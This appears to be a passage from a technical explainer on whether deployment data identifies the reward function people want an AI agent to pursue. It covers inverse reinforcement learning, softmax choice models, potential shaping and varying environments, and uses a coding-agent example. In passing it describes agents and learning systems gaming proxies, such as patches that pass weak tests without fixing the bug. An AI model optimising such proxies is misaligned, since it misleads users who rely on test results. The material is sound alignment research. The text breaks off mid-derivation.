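# Designing agent deployments as experiments that can identify intended objectives

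## What does it mean to identify an intended objective?

Many AI agents have to learn what people want from indirect evidence, such as people's actions, their choices between two outputs, and their ratings of the agent's work. The intended objective is the reward function that represents what the people served by an agent want from it. A reward function is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Evidence identifies the intended objective if an unlimited amount of it would rule out every other candidate, except those that differ only in ways that never change a decision. Evidence from ordinary use often fails to identify the objective because several candidates fit it equally well. The deployer (the company or team that puts the agent to work) may be able to fix this as an experimenter would, by deliberately changing the conditions of use and observing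 how people respond.

### A coding agent with three possible aims

Take a coding agent: a language model that reads a bug report, edits the program and submits a patch, which is a proposed set of changes to the code. Its users might value three things in a patch. The automated tests pass (T), the bug is really fixed (B), and the change is small (C). Score each as 1 if the patch has the property and 0 if it does not, and let the users' reward be a weighted sum,

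$$r = w_T T + w_B B + w_C C.$$

Suppose the deployer knows T, B and C for every patch but does not know the weights. It shows users pairs of patches, logs which one they take, and tries to infer the weights from the log.

All three concerns arise in real projects. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review agent-written patches much as they would any other. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some of those patches did not resolve the reported issue, while others broke code elsewhere or fell below the project's standards. On size, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) quotes a maintainer who "would really prefer smaller granular PRs"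 (pull requests, the form in which patches arrive). In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), excessive size accounted for 1.5% of the rejections of agents' patches and none of the rejections of human ones.

### States, actions and rewards

Submitting a patch is the last step of a longer process. We can describe that process in terms from reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. A state is the situation at one moment, which here consists of the current code, the bug report and the test results so far. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as editing a file or running the tests. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and a policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. Reward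 $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later reward counts less. The best policy maximizes the average discounted total.

An environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor, without a reward function. A task is an environment together with any extra reward specific to the job. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) introduced this distinction to separate what people want in every task from what they want in a particular one. In its example of a self-driving car, courtesy to pedestrians matters on every trip, whereas a reward for parallel parking applies only to that manoeuvre. For the coding agent, the weights on T, B and C stay the same across jobs, and a request to make the program start faster adds a reward for that job.

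Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. Structural econometricians worked on the same problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they tried to recover people's preferences from records of their choices over time. Machine-learning researchers came to it separately around 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields' mathematics is nearly identical.

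"Roughly optimal" needs a precise meaning, since people do not always pick the option they value more. The usual model is softmax choice, which economists call logit. For two patches $x$ and $y$ it sets

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)/\sigma}}{e^{r(x)/\sigma} + e^{r(y)/\sigma}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x) - r(y)]/\sigma}}.$$

The number $\sigma$ measures noise in users' choices. Users almost always take the better patch when $\sigma$ is near zero and choose almost at random when it is very large. In a longer process, the same formula applies to actions, with the immediate reward replaced by the action's long-run value $Q(s,a)$, which adds the discounted value of whatever follows. Nothing follows a choice between two finished patches, so the reward alone is enough. The pairwise version is also called the Bradley–Terry model, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison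 Data?* (2026) describes it as a popular way to learn preferences from comparisons, which developers commonly use to build reward models for aligning language models.

The formula leaves the reward ambiguous in two ways, both harmless here. Adding the same constant to the reward of every patch doesn't change the choice probabilities, because only the difference $r(x) - r(y)$ enters the formula. Amin and colleagues prove that, for rewards on states, adding a constant is the only change that leaves the best behaviour the same in every possible task. Doubling both the weights and $\sigma$ doesn't change the choice probabilities either, because they depend on differences in value and on the noise scale, as in the model in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026). Setting $\sigma = 1$ fixes the unit, which is enough as long as the weights are used only to rank patches.

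### What ordinary tasks can and cannot reveal

On an ordinary task with perfect tests, a patch passes exactly when it fixes the bug, so T and B are both 1 or both 0. The difference in scores between two patches is then $(1,1,0)$ for a working patch minus a broken one of the same size, $(0,0,1)$ for a small patch minus a large one when both work, and $(1,1,-1)$ for a large working patch minus a small broken one.

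The softmax formula turns each of these into an equation. If $P$ is the share of users who take the first patch, then the log-odds, $\log[P/(1-P)]$, equal the difference in reward. Unlimited choices on all three comparisons would therefore give the deployer exact values for

- $w_T + w_B$, from $(1,1,0)$;
- $w_C$, from $(0,0,1)$;
- $w_T + w_B - w_C$, from $(1,1,-1)$.

The last quantity is the first minus the second, so it adds no information. This leaves two independent equations for three unknowns, which means the difference vectors have rank 2. A longer list would not help, because on ordinary tasks the first two entries of every difference vector are equal, and no collection of such vectors has a rank above 2. The deployer learns the weight on C and the sum of the weights on T and B, but not the individual weights on T and B.

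The table shows three sets of users who want quite different things. Each entry is the percentage of users in that set who would choose the first patch named. The last column is for a comparison that never comes up in ordinary tasks.

| Weights on (T, B, C) | Working over broken | Small over large | Large and working over small and broken | Tests pass, bug remains, over bug fixed, tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
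| (2, 0, 0.5) | 88% | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 88% | 62% | 82% | 50% |
| (0, 2, 0.5) | 88% | 62% | 82% | 12% |

Econometricians call such candidates observationally equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, define a function of the unknowns as identified if all observationally equivalent candidates give it the same value. By that definition, the log identifies the sum $w_T + w_B$ but neither term.

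For some purposes, knowing the sum is enough. An agent that will only meet ordinary tasks can serve all three groups equally well, and Amin and colleagues make the same point about an agent that faces one unchanging task, since it can copy what people did. The sum is no longer enough when the patch that passes the tests isn't the one that fixes the bug. Users in the top row would then want the patch that passes the tests, perhaps because a release depends on them, and users in the bottom row would want the one that fixes the bug. Optimisation tends to expose such differences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which learning systems met a measurable stand-in for the goal but missed the goal itself, and mentions generated code that passes its unit tests but contains subtle security flaws.

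### More data cures noise, not ambiguity

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probabilities that generated them, and the second goes from those probabilities to the quantities that describe behaviour. For the coding agent, this means going from logged choices to choice probabilities, and then to weights. Estimation deals with the error left by a finite sample, while identification concerns whether the answer would be unique without that error. Manski, in *Identification Problems In The Social Sciences*, defines identification by the conclusions that a sample of unlimited size would support.

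Noise in people's choices makes an objective harder to estimate. When METR showed maintainers human-written patches that their projects had merged, the maintainers accepted only about 68%. But collecting more choices reduces the error. If the true sum $w_T + w_B$ is 2, then 10,000 choices between a working and a broken patch give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03, and a million choices reduce that to 0.003. Those million choices, however, do not reduce the uncertainty about $w_T - w_B$ at all.

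A prior does not resolve this ambiguity. Suppose the deployer starts with independent normal priors of equal variance on $w_T$ and $w_B$. Ordinary choices sharpen the belief about the sum but leave the belief about the difference unchanged, so any single estimate of the split comes from the prior. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result about the ambiguity between what people value and what they attend to. Without restrictions that separate the two, neither a prior, a larger reward model, nor more passively collected comparisons can recover the reward.

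Definitions of identification can assume data that ordinary deployments don't produce. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if an "infinite, exhaustive" dataset would suffice to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. A log of ordinary tasks can be infinite without being exhaustive, because it never includes the comparison in the table's final column.

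### One task with weak tests

Now let the deployer add one task with badly written tests. One patch passes them without fixing the bug, the other fixes the bug but fails them, and the two are equally small. Their difference is $(1,-1,0)$, and the log-odds of choosing the first patch are $w_T - w_B$. No combination of the earlier vectors produces this one, so the rank rises to 3. The rest is school algebra. Write $s$ for the sum from the ordinary tasks and $d$ for the difference from the new one:

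$$w_T = \frac{s + d}{2}, \qquad w_B = \frac{s - d}{2}.$$

If 12% of users take the patch that merely passes the tests, then $d$ is about $-2$. With $s = 2$, the weights are 0 on tests and 2 on repair, which rules out the other two rows of the table. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proves the general rule that softmax choices between pairs identify the weights if and only if the difference vectors span the whole space of features.

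The difference $(1,-1,0)$ requires tests that accept a wrong patch and also reject a correct one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) calls these faults weak specification and solution bias. Tests with only the first fault would also work, because they allow a comparison between a patch that passes and fixes the bug and one that passes without fixing it. That difference is $(0,1,0)$, which measures $w_B$ directly and also brings the rank to 3.

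Tasks like this are easy to find. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks, and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. In one task, the program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. A correct patch converts the password to text first, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the harder SWE-Bench Pro. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was that the tests under-check the requested feature. An automated review identified this fault in 4.1% of the tasks. The audit also found tests that require details the instructions never mention, so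 correct patches fail.

These figures also show that T and B disagree fairly often on ordinary tasks, contrary to the assumption that they always agree. But a deployer whose only check is the test suite records every passing patch as a working one, and a user who sees only that the tests passed will choose as if the bug were gone. Users' choices can't show how much they mind a flaw they don't know about. The extra task can therefore distinguish T from B only if the deployer knows which patch is faulty and lets users see the fault, for instance by running the program with a numeric password in front of them.

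Adding one new task gives the comparisons full rank, which identifies the weights, but estimating them accurately takes many choices on that task. If users are evenly split, 100 choices give $w_T - w_B$ with a standard error of 0.2, and halving that error takes 400 choices in total. Bower and Balzano's bound on the error has $\lambda$ in its denominator, a number that measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction where they vary least. The weights are identified exactly when $\lambda$ is above zero. If one comparison in a hundred comes from the new task and the rest are spread evenly across the three ordinary kinds, $\lambda$ is only 0.02. The weights are then identified, but a deployer with a small log would still know little about how they divide.

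The calculation also depends on two assumptions that it can't be used to test. The first is that the same weights apply to both sets of tasks, since the sum comes from one set and the difference from the other. Amin and colleagues build this invariance into their model. The second is that reward is a weighted sum of the features. If users care about passing tests mainly when the bug is also fixed, reward needs a fourth term for doing both. There are then four unknowns, but the task with $(1,-1,0)$ brings the rank only to 3, so the deployer needs another comparison, such as one between a patch that only passes the tests and one that also fixes the bug.

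### What the deployer can change, and whose objective counts

A deployer can vary three things in an experiment: the task, the evaluator and the constraints on the agent. The evaluator is the person or model whose approval, rating or comparison serves as evidence. An evaluator who sees only a row of green ticks responds to T, while one who runs the repaired program can respond to B. A constraint such as a cap on the number of lines in a patch forces a choice between a small change and a thorough one, and what users are willing to give up is evidence about $w_C$. Rawat and Rust treat the chance to experiment as a "luxury", since researchers in both fields usually work with behaviour that someone else recorded. A deployer, however, already sets many of these conditions and can often assign them at random.

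The objective under study belongs to the people the agent serves. In the example, these are the users, whose weights may differ from those of the engineers who wrote the tests or the maintainers of the code. Comparing patches cannot settle whose weights should count, so the deployer has to decide that before the experiment starts. The weights a trained agent acts on are a separate unknown. An agent may fix bugs only because that makes the tests pass, even when its users care only about the repair.

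## Why does one fixed deployment leave the objective ambiguous?

A choice between two finished patches has no further consequences, so the share of users who take each one directly measures a difference in reward. Most actions at work do affect what happens later. Suppose the developers who supervise a coding agent nearly always tell it to write a test before fixing a bug. They may value the test itself, or they may want only the repair and find that it goes better with a test in place. Both motives produce the same instructions as long as tests help repairs in the same way every time. A deployment with fixed tasks shows the deployer how often people take each action in each state, and what happens next. With unlimited data, the deployer would know those probabilities exactly but still couldn't determine the reward from them.

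### Rewards that make an observed policy optimal

Start with people who never make mistakes, so that their policy $\pi$ picks a best action in every state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which such a policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy is optimal if and only if every action $a$ satisfies

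$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The matrix $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities when people take action $a$ in every state, and $P_\pi$ holds those under the observed policy. The vector $(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state under that policy, because it equals $R + \beta P_\pi R + \beta^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$, the reward now plus the discounted average reward at each later step. Multiplying by $P_a$ gives the average value of the next state after action $a$. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action has an average next-state value at least as high as that of any alternative.

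A constant reward always satisfies the condition. If every state gives a reward of $c$, then every state has the long-run value $c/(1-\beta)$, so it makes no difference where an action leads. The left side is therefore zero for every action, whatever people did. If rewards can also depend on actions, another uninformative explanation is a reward of 1 for whatever people did in each state and 0 for anything else, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

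Many more plausible candidates lie between these extremes. The inequalities are linear, so any weighted average of two rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them, and the identified set is a solid region with flat sides. Ng and Russell picked one point from this set by preferring rewards under which the observed actions are better than the alternatives by a wide margin and few states have nonzero reward. This rule may be sensible, but it is a preference for certain explanations and adds no evidence about what people want.

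### Harmless ambiguity and the kind that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why the identified set is so large. One, which they call representational, covers harmless differences of unit and added constant, such as the one between the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1. The constant reward also belongs in this category. Someone who is indifferent may act exactly as a person with real preferences would, so no series of experiments can rule indifference out. Their definition of successful identification therefore requires the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

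The other kind is experimental ambiguity, in which two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments but not in the one being observed. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid of squares divided by walls, where an agent takes a shortest path from any starting square to a square marked x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also receive a smaller reward at another square, y, and go through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move on this grid. After the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. A further layout shows that the agent prefers y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most 4, which gives some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

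Amin and Singh also measured how inaccurate reward estimates from a single environment can be. They simulated a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They generated 100 random wall layouts and tried a range of settings for a selection rule like Ng and Russell's on each. The best combination of layout and setting still had an average error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately. That is more than half the full range of the reward, even though the learner saw the agent's complete policy.

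### Softmax choices leave one free number per state

Perfect choosers reveal which action is best but not by how much. Softmax choosers reveal more, since they take a slightly worse action often and a much worse one rarely. Their behaviour rules out a constant reward unless they choose evenly among all actions in every state. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much these choice frequencies narrow down the reward.

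Recall that $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, and that $\sigma$ is the noise in people's choices. Define the value of a state as $V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, a smooth version of the value of its best action. The softmax formula then becomes $\sigma \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus $\beta$ times the average value of the next state $s'$, rearranging gives

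$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) - \beta\, E[V(s') \mid s,a] + V(s).$$

The log supplies $\pi$ and the transition probabilities, and Cao and colleagues take $\beta$ and $\sigma$ as known, so only $V$ is missing. They prove that the log contains no information about $V$. Replacing $V$ in the formula with any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state gives exactly one reward that has $v$ as its value function and the observed policy as its softmax policy.

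The proof starts by using $v$ as the value of future states. Under this reward, the long-run value of an action is then $\sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. Substituting that into the definition of $V$ gives back $v(s)$, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the definition of $V$, and only one function can do so when $\beta$ is below 1.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy provides $k-1$ independent probabilities per state, or $n(k-1)$ in total, which leaves $n$ numbers free. One of these only adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless, but the other $n-1$ can matter.

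### Two rewards, one policy

The smallest example has two states and two actions. *Stay* always keeps a person in the current state, and *switch* always moves them to the other one. Let $\beta = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1$, and suppose people take each action half the time in both states. The natural logarithm of each action's probability is then $\ln(1/2)$, or about −0.693.

Taking $v = (0,0)$ removes the last two terms of the formula and gives a reward of −0.693 everywhere. With $v = (1,0)$, state 1 has value 1 and state 2 has value 0. In state 1, the reward is then $-0.693 - 0.9 + 1 = -0.593$ for staying and $-0.693 - 0 + 1 = 0.307$ for switching. In state 2, the reward is −0.693 for staying and $-0.693 - 0.9 = -1.593$ for switching.

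To check that both rewards explain the behaviour, add 0.9 times the value of the next state to each one.

| State and action | Flat reward | Its long-run value | Uneven reward | Its long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.593 | 0.307 |
| State 1, switch | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| State 2, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| State 2, switch | −0.693 | −0.693 | −1.593 | −0.693 |

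Under either reward, the two actions in each state have equal long-run values, so people choose evenly between them. The state values are also consistent with these action values, since two actions worth 0.307 each give $\log(2e^{0.307}) = 1$ and two worth −0.693 each give 0. But someone with the flat reward is indifferent to everything, while someone with the uneven reward likes leaving state 1 and dislikes leaving state 2. The later consequences of each move exactly offset those preferences.

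The flat reward is one example of what results from setting $v$ to zero, which always gives $r = \sigma \log \pi(a|s)$, a reward for doing whatever people usually do. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same zero-value reward in a setting that allows continuous states and actions, and extends the identifiability results to that setting.

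### Potential shaping

Compared with the flat reward, the uneven reward subtracts 0.9 for any action that leads to state 1, then adds 1 at the next step, when the person is in state 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now, so the two changes cancel. A person who starts in state 1 gets the extra 1 without the earlier subtraction, but they get it whatever they do next.

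The same transformation appears in reinforcement learning, where designers often add small rewards as hints, for example for getting closer to a goal. An agent may learn to collect these hints instead of reaching the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a designer can take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\beta\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing the best policy. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Setting $\Phi = -v$ gives the last two terms of the formula above. This makes it harder to infer a person's reward, because their true reward could contain such a term without affecting their behaviour.

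Whether shaping stays harmless when the environment changes depends on how the reward is written. Ng and colleagues attach the shaping term to the state where the agent actually arrives, so it adjusts when the transitions change. The rewards in the two-state example attach it to the action. Switching out of state 2 carries an extra penalty of 0.9 because switching used to lead to state 1. If the deployer changes where switching leads, the penalty stays at 0.9 and the shaping terms no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust make the general point that shaped rewards which agree under one set of transitions predict different behaviour under another.

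Making the reward depend on the state an action leads to doesn't remove the problem, because it introduces another ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that only the average reward of an action affects behaviour. Suppose an edit repairs the program half the time. Giving a reward of 1 for either outcome produces the same average as giving 2 for success and 0 for failure, so both lead to the same decisions until the odds change. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

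### Economists found the same gap

Structural econometricians reached this result from a different account of why people seem to choose at random. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each action has a bonus or penalty, called a shock, that the person sees but the analyst does not, such as a good mood or a looming deadline. The person always takes the action that is best once the shocks are included. If the shocks are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the observed choices follow a softmax exactly. In IRL, the softmax usually comes from an added reward for keeping behaviour random. Rawat and Rust show that this added reward equals the average of the shocks people act on, which is why the two fields' equations match.

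The same reward therefore still cannot be identified. Rust showed in 1994 that such models are generically not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined the degree of underidentification. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the present and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. If the analyst fixes them differently, another set fits equally well. Even far-sighted behaviour is indistinguishable from short-sighted behaviour, since a model with $\beta = 0$ can reproduce any policy. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the log alone whether developers who ask for tests first think about later repairs at all.

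Magnac and Thesmar show that when the discount factor and the shock distribution are fixed, the data identify one quantity without any assumption about the reference action. This quantity is the gain from taking some action now and the reference action next, compared with taking the reference action both times, when the person behaves optimally afterwards. The analyst cannot split this difference between two plans into present and future parts.

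The usual remedy is an anchor, an action whose reward the analyst claims to know in every state. This supplies the missing $n$ numbers, which determine all the other rewards. Some anchors are credible. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up a story to zero, with no later rewards. Other anchors are chosen mostly for convenience, and a small error in one can cause large errors in the other rewards. In the two-state example, suppose the deployer assumes that staying has a reward of zero in either state. The only reward that then fits is zero everywhere. If staying in state 1 actually has a reward of 1, the true rewards for switching are 10 from state 1 and −9 from state 2, but the mistaken model still fits the log perfectly. The error of 1 grows about tenfold because a person who stays collects that reward at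 every step, and with $\beta = 0.9$ an endless stream of 1s is worth 10.

### Comparisons leave a different gap

A deployer can collect demonstrations from a fixed deployment and can also have evaluators compare recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues describe each kind of data by the rewards it leaves indistinguishable. Two rewards are indistinguishable from demonstrations if they produce the same behaviour, and from comparisons if they rank all trajectories the same way.

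In the two-state example, suppose evaluators watch two one-step clips that both begin in state 1, one of a person staying and one of a person switching, and choose between them by softmax on the reward inside each clip. They split evenly under the flat reward, but under the uneven reward the clips' rewards differ by 0.9, so 71% prefer the clip with the switch. A single comparison can therefore separate two rewards that no amount of behaviour could, but only if evaluators ignore what happens after the clip ends. If they also count the value of the state each clip leads to, both clips are worth 0.307 under the uneven reward and the split is even again.

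Longer clips don't help. Over an endless trajectory, the deposits and refunds cancel in pairs, so the uneven reward adds only $v$ of the starting state to the total. Two endless trajectories from the same state therefore compare the same way under both rewards.

Better analysis of the same evidence cannot remove the ambiguity either. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a quantity leaves the reward ambiguous, anything computed from that quantity leaves it at least as ambiguous.

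### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

A deployer may not need the missing numbers. Skalse and colleagues count data as good enough for a given use if any two rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same result in that use. Copying people's behaviour in the same environment easily meets this criterion. Predictions about new conditions, which economists call counterfactuals, are harder cases. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives conditions that show which counterfactuals meet it.

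Rewards that fit the same softmax choices still make the same predictions after the deployer adds a known amount to each. Suppose the deployer pays people a bonus worth 1 for staying in state 1. Under both rewards in the example, people in state 1 will then stay 84% of the time, and people in state 2 will move there 67% of the time. The deposits still cancel because the bonus does not change the transitions. So if an agent that serves people across several jobs gets a new task that only adds a known reward within a familiar environment, any reward that fits people's softmax choices will recommend the same behaviour. The deployer needs to know the bonus in the units of the reward, not just in dollars.

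Removing an action is safe for the same reason, provided the set of states doesn't change. The deployer could predict how developers would behave if the agent no longer let them skip the tests, even without knowing why developers run them.

The flat and uneven rewards do, however, predict different responses to a percentage change. Suppose a new policy doubles the reward of everything people do in state 1. The flat reward there falls from −0.693 to −1.386, and the predicted share of people who move from state 2 to state 1 drops to 35%. Under the uneven reward, that share is 49%. Adding a constant to the reward, which is otherwise harmless, also changes the prediction here. If we add 0.693 to the flat reward, it is zero everywhere, so doubling it does nothing and the predicted share is 50%.

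Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how this affects policy advice. In a simulated model of firms that enter and leave a market, the analyst can't estimate fixed costs, entry costs and the scrap value of a closed firm all at once, and usually sets one of them to zero. The model fits the observed entries and exits perfectly whether fixed costs or the scrap value is set to zero. But setting fixed costs to zero inflates the estimated profits, and the other two estimates must then rise to match how often firms actually enter and leave. A subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs looks far more powerful in this model than it would be. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can give a prediction with the wrong sign.

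In their second case, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used real data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of changing land use were zero. They added land resale prices as a measure of long-run value, and this led them to reject the zero-cost assumption. The old and new models still predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax. A false assumption can therefore leave one of a model's forecasts unaffected and make another badly wrong.

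Predicting behaviour is also easier than predicting how much people benefit. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying the behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the change in welfare. Differences in welfare between starting states can't be identified without further assumptions. Under the flat reward, a person is equally well off starting in either state, while under the uneven reward, starting in state 1 is better by 1. A deployer choosing a default setting for new users would want to know which reward is right, but couldn't learn it from what users do afterwards.

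For a coding agent, changes in the transitions matter most, since each new version changes what its actions lead to. Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirm that behaviour after such a change is generally not identified. Assuming a particular form for the reward can restore the prediction, as it does for most of the published examples they examined, but only if the assumed form is correct. Once an agent can repair bugs reliably without writing a test first, developers who wanted only the repair will stop asking for tests, while those who wanted the tests will keep asking. We can't tell from the old log which group is larger, but we can by watching what developers do with the new agent. Cao and colleagues prove that a second, sufficiently different environment identifies the reward up to a constant.

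## Which changes of task are enough to pin the objective down?

A new version of the coding agent gives the deployer a second environment, but this helps identify the reward only if the versions differ in the right way and developers still want the same things. The deployer can check how the versions differ before anyone uses the new one.

### One reward, two sets of state values

For people who follow the softmax model, one environment determines the reward except for the long-run value of each state. A second environment has unknown state values of its own, so at first it seems to raise as many questions as it answers. But the reward must be the same in both. Write $\beta_1$, $\pi_1$ and $v_1$ for the discount factor, the observed policy and the unknown values in the first environment, and $\beta_2$, $\pi_2$ and $v_2$ for those in the second. The formula for the reward then gives two expressions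 for the same number:

$$\sigma\log\pi_1(a|s) - \beta_1 E_1[v_1(s')\mid s,a] + v_1(s) = \sigma\log\pi_2(a|s) - \beta_2 E_2[v_2(s')\mid s,a] + v_2(s).$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ average over the next state in each environment. Moving the unknowns to the left gives, for each action $a$,

$$(I-\beta_1P_a^1)\,v_1-(I-\beta_2P_a^2)\,v_2=\sigma\log\pi_2(a|\cdot)-\sigma\log\pi_1(a|\cdot).$$

The two logs supply the right side. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this makes $|A||S|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stacked the equations for all the actions into one matrix,

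$$M=\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1P^1_{a_1} & -(I-\beta_2P^2_{a_1})\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta_1P^1_{a_{|A|}} & -(I-\beta_2P^2_{a_{|A|}})\end{pmatrix}.$$

They proved that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if $M$ has rank $2|S|-1$. The rank can't be higher, because adding $c$ to every reward raises $v_1$ by $c/(1-\beta_1)$ and $v_2$ by $c/(1-\beta_2)$ without changing either policy. If the rank is lower, some other change to $v_1$ and $v_2$ also cancels out of every equation, and it changes the reward by more than a constant while leaving both policies the same.

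Cao and colleagues earlier called two environments value-distinguishing if the equation $(I-\beta_1P_a^1)w=(I-\beta_2P_a^2)\tilde w$ can hold for every action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Rolland and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the rank condition, since if one of the functions is constant the other must be too. The rank condition is easier to use because a computer can check it directly. It also involves only transition probabilities and discount factors, so the deployer can test a planned change without any data on how people respond. A third environment adds another $|S|$ unknowns, which raises the required rank to $3|S|-1$.

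A change of task cannot pin the objective down if both environments have the same transitions and the same discount factor, because the two halves of $M$ then differ only in sign and its rank is $|S|$. Adding a known bonus to the reward or removing an action leaves the transitions unchanged, so neither change helps identify the missing state values.

Changing the transitions works much better. Rolland and colleagues generated random transitions for 18 states and 5 actions, and in all 100 trials the rank was 35, the $2\times18-1$ required. They also tried a grid of 100 squares where an attempted move sometimes ends in a random neighbouring square. Reducing the chance of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2, while keeping the discount factor at 0.9, was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. However, random transitions are an easier test than a real deployment, because a product update usually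 changes only a few of the things an agent can do.

The logs must also cover the whole environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine the reward in states people never visit, in addition to the ambiguity from shaping. A second environment can't help with states that people visit in neither environment.

### The two-state example with a lower discount factor

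In the two-state example, people chose evenly between staying and switching under both the flat and uneven rewards when the discount factor was 0.9. If the discount factor falls to 0.5 and the transitions stay the same, people with the flat reward are still indifferent, so they still choose evenly. Under the uneven reward, going to state 1 gives 0.9 less reward now than going to state 2, and 1 more at the next step. That later 1 is discounted to 0.5, so going to state 1 is worse by 0.4. In both states, people with this reward therefore choose the action that leads to state 2 about 60% of the time.

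The same thing happens with any shaping term $\beta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that adding such a term is the only kind of change to the reward that leaves softmax behaviour the same. A term that cancels at $\beta_1$ leaves a remainder of $(\beta_1-\beta_2)\Phi(s')$ at $\beta_2$. This remainder is a reward for reaching $s'$, and it affects choices unless every action leads to the same average $\Phi$.

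This explains the simpler condition that Rolland and colleagues derive for two discount factors in one environment. Subtract the transition matrix of each other action from that of the first action, and stack the results. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this stack has rank $|S|-1$, which means that only a constant $\Phi$ has the same average after every action. In the example,

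$$P_{\text{stay}}-P_{\text{switch}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, as required for two states.

We can also work backwards from the choices to the reward. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the unknown values of the two states at a discount factor of 0.9, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ their values at 0.5. If the deployer sees the 60–40 split, the four equations are

- $0.1x_1-0.5y_1=-0.22$, for staying in state 1;
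- $0.1x_2-0.5y_2=0.18$, for staying in state 2;
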